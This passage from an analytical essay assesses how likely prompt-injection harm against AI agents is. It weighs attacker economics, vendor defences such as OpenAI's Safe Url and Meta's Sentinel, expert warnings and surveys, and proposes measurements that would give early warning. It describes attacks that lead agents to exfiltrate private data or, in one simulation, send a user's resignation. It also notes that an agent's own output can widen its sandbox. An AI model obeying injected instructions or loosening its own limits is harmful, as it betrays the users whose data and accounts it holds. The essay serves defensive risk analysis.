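A criminal who would only break even on prompt injection would still prefer ordinary phishing if it would earn $1,000 from the same 100,000 people. A mail provider may also notice 100,000 copies of one message and block them. These are good reasons to expect attacks to start slowly, but they become weaker if people let agents sort their mail, because a criminal who wants to deceive the person then has to get past the agent first.

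Skilled attackers also have a legal way to earn money from what they find. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) announced rewards of up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one Muse user. The three coding-agent vendors in Guan's case paid between $100 and $1,337. A thief who made $200 per victim would need 650 victims to earn $130,000, and would risk prison. Rewards as large as Muse's should attract many of the people capable of inventing a new attack. They offer nothing to someone who has rented a ready-made tool, and little to a spy who wants one particular person's email.

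### Sturdier models and limits that are on by default

Models have become much harder to hijack with simple attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to a third party. The model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows about. If it doesn't, a separate check called Safe Url is meant to detect the transfer and either block it or show the user what would be sent.

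OpenAI can count only the attacks it knows about, and those that get through may be the hardest to notice. The most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. OpenAI cites one from 2025 that worked half the time in testing, and says filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist them better than a person would, but concedes that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. Many agents will presumably run on cheaper models, which were often easier to hijack in tests. Attackers can also switch to better models as these become available, as Google DeepMind's agent swarm did.

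Vendors have an advantage over attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the company's own browser agent. This model could test each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one simulated attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks the model had found and released the new version to every Atlas user. Such a cycle can keep $o$ low only if OpenAI finds most new attacks before criminals do.

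Better defaults would reduce $d$. Meta's Muse limits its agent by default, whereas users of Claude Code's sandbox have to find a setting. Each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, and inside it the agent runs in a container without access to real credentials. The agent can interact with the outside world only through a component called Sentinel, which it can't override. Sheasha explains that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack.

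This is Meta's account of its own product, and Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes. Meta also reported that Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, is vulnerable to adaptive injection attacks when used as an agent, as many competing models are. The limits would therefore have to stop some attacks that the model does not.

They can do that only for actions that the user hasn't allowed. Poireault reported a warning from Fogel, the OWASP contributor, that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. In other attacks, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Careful engineering can prevent those changes, but the misuse of approved actions is harder to avoid in a shopping agent, which must be allowed to buy things.

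### What experts and surveys say

OpenAI has repeatedly said that injection remains unsolved. When it launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer called injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", and Willison welcomed the admission. In November OpenAI said it expected adversaries to keep developing attacks. In December it wrote that injection, much like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that the company could materially reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* tells users that some network features carry injection risks that the industry's defences don't yet fully address, and lets users decide whether to accept them.

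OpenAI sells agents, so its admissions are more persuasive than its optimism. But a problem can be unsolved and still cause harm at a low rate. Scams are unsolved too, and most people use email and online banking on a given day without losing money. Total losses from scams are still large, as in the model, where each use is fairly safe but the total harm across all uses is not small.

Fogel also considers injection unsolved, and argues that "Most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them." He works for the security company Pillar Security, and his talk is one contributor's judgement rather than a measurement by OWASP. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned more broadly that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection (Fortune, 2025).

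David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, warned in a December 2025 post that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if developers build language models into their applications without designing for it. The comparison is useful because SQL injection also became a mass problem only after a vulnerable technology had spread to many websites.

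Thousands of website owners each had to fix their own code, whereas Meta or OpenAI can update every user's personal agent at once. That makes a long wave of breaches less likely for the big consumer products, though one new attack could affect many of their users before the update arrives. Agents that companies build for themselves are more like the old websites, as are the GitHub workflows that Fendley and colleagues found open to hijacking, although most of those workflows depend on a few shared components.

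Willison worries that a lack of disasters makes people careless. At the end of 2025 he endorsed an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who compared using insecure agents to NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each launch that went well despite a known fault made the fault seem more acceptable. In the model, a year with few incidents may lead users to grant more access and turn off more checks, which raises $d$ for the following year. The high approval rates in Claude Code are consistent with this, but they could also mean that the product has earned more trust.

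None of these statements comes with a probability or a date, so it would be hard to show later that any of them was wrong.

Surveys provide numbers, but these cover more than prompt injection and tool misuse in agents. Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap* summarises a 2026 Check Point report in which 78% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected AI-related security incident in the past year. That figure covers every kind of AI incident, so an employee who pasted a confidential file into a chatbot could count. The report also found that 77% of organisations had updated their AI security strategies but only 26% could enforce them. This agrees with Fogel's complaint about governance, though Check Point sells cloud security and so, again, the source has a commercial interest in the finding.

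Insurance claims would be more informative, because a claim requires a loss and somebody checks the claim. The breach reports that companies must file with regulators would also be more informative. Neither insurers nor regulators appear to have published figures that separate prompt injection from other causes.

### Measurements that would reveal a change early

Confirmed victims are too few to give early warning of a rising incident rate. Suppose a catalogue records an average of two harmful injections per period, the number ROGUE-AI recorded, and the cases are independent. It would still record five or more in about 5% of periods by chance alone. If the true rate rose to two and a half times that level, as in the invented example, the catalogue would still record two or fewer in about 12% of periods. A real increase could therefore go unnoticed for a year or more, and a single bad month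 could be mistaken for a trend.

Near misses are far more common than incidents and would show a change sooner. Each time Safe Url stops a transfer that an injection caused, the model has obeyed a hostile instruction without doing harm. OpenAI describes such cases as rare but doesn't give a number. Meta could count the equivalent refusals by Sentinel. If the companies published these counts every month, along with the number of active agents and tasks, outsiders could see a rise in $o$ well before anyone lost money. The companies would have to mark each change to their detectors, because a better detector finds more cases even when $o$ stays the same.

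Other measurements would track the remaining factors:

- For $h$, the number of hostile items per million emails, pages and files that agents read, with copies of the same text counted separately from new ones.
- For $o$ before an attack spreads, the success rate of newly written adaptive attacks against the current version of a product, repeated every few months with the same budget and the best attacking model then available.
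- For $d$, the share of agents that can send email or spend money without asking, and the share of their purchases that customers dispute. Payment companies such as Stripe are well placed to measure disputes.

Criminals' behaviour could provide a warning even if vendors publish nothing. Injection tools are probably earning their users money if customers keep renewing subscriptions at $150 a month or more, and probably aren't if the sellers disappear after a few months. Bounty payments offer a similar check on defences. A company that raises its reward and still receives few valid reports has better evidence that its product is secure than one that has never offered enough to attract a serious attempt.
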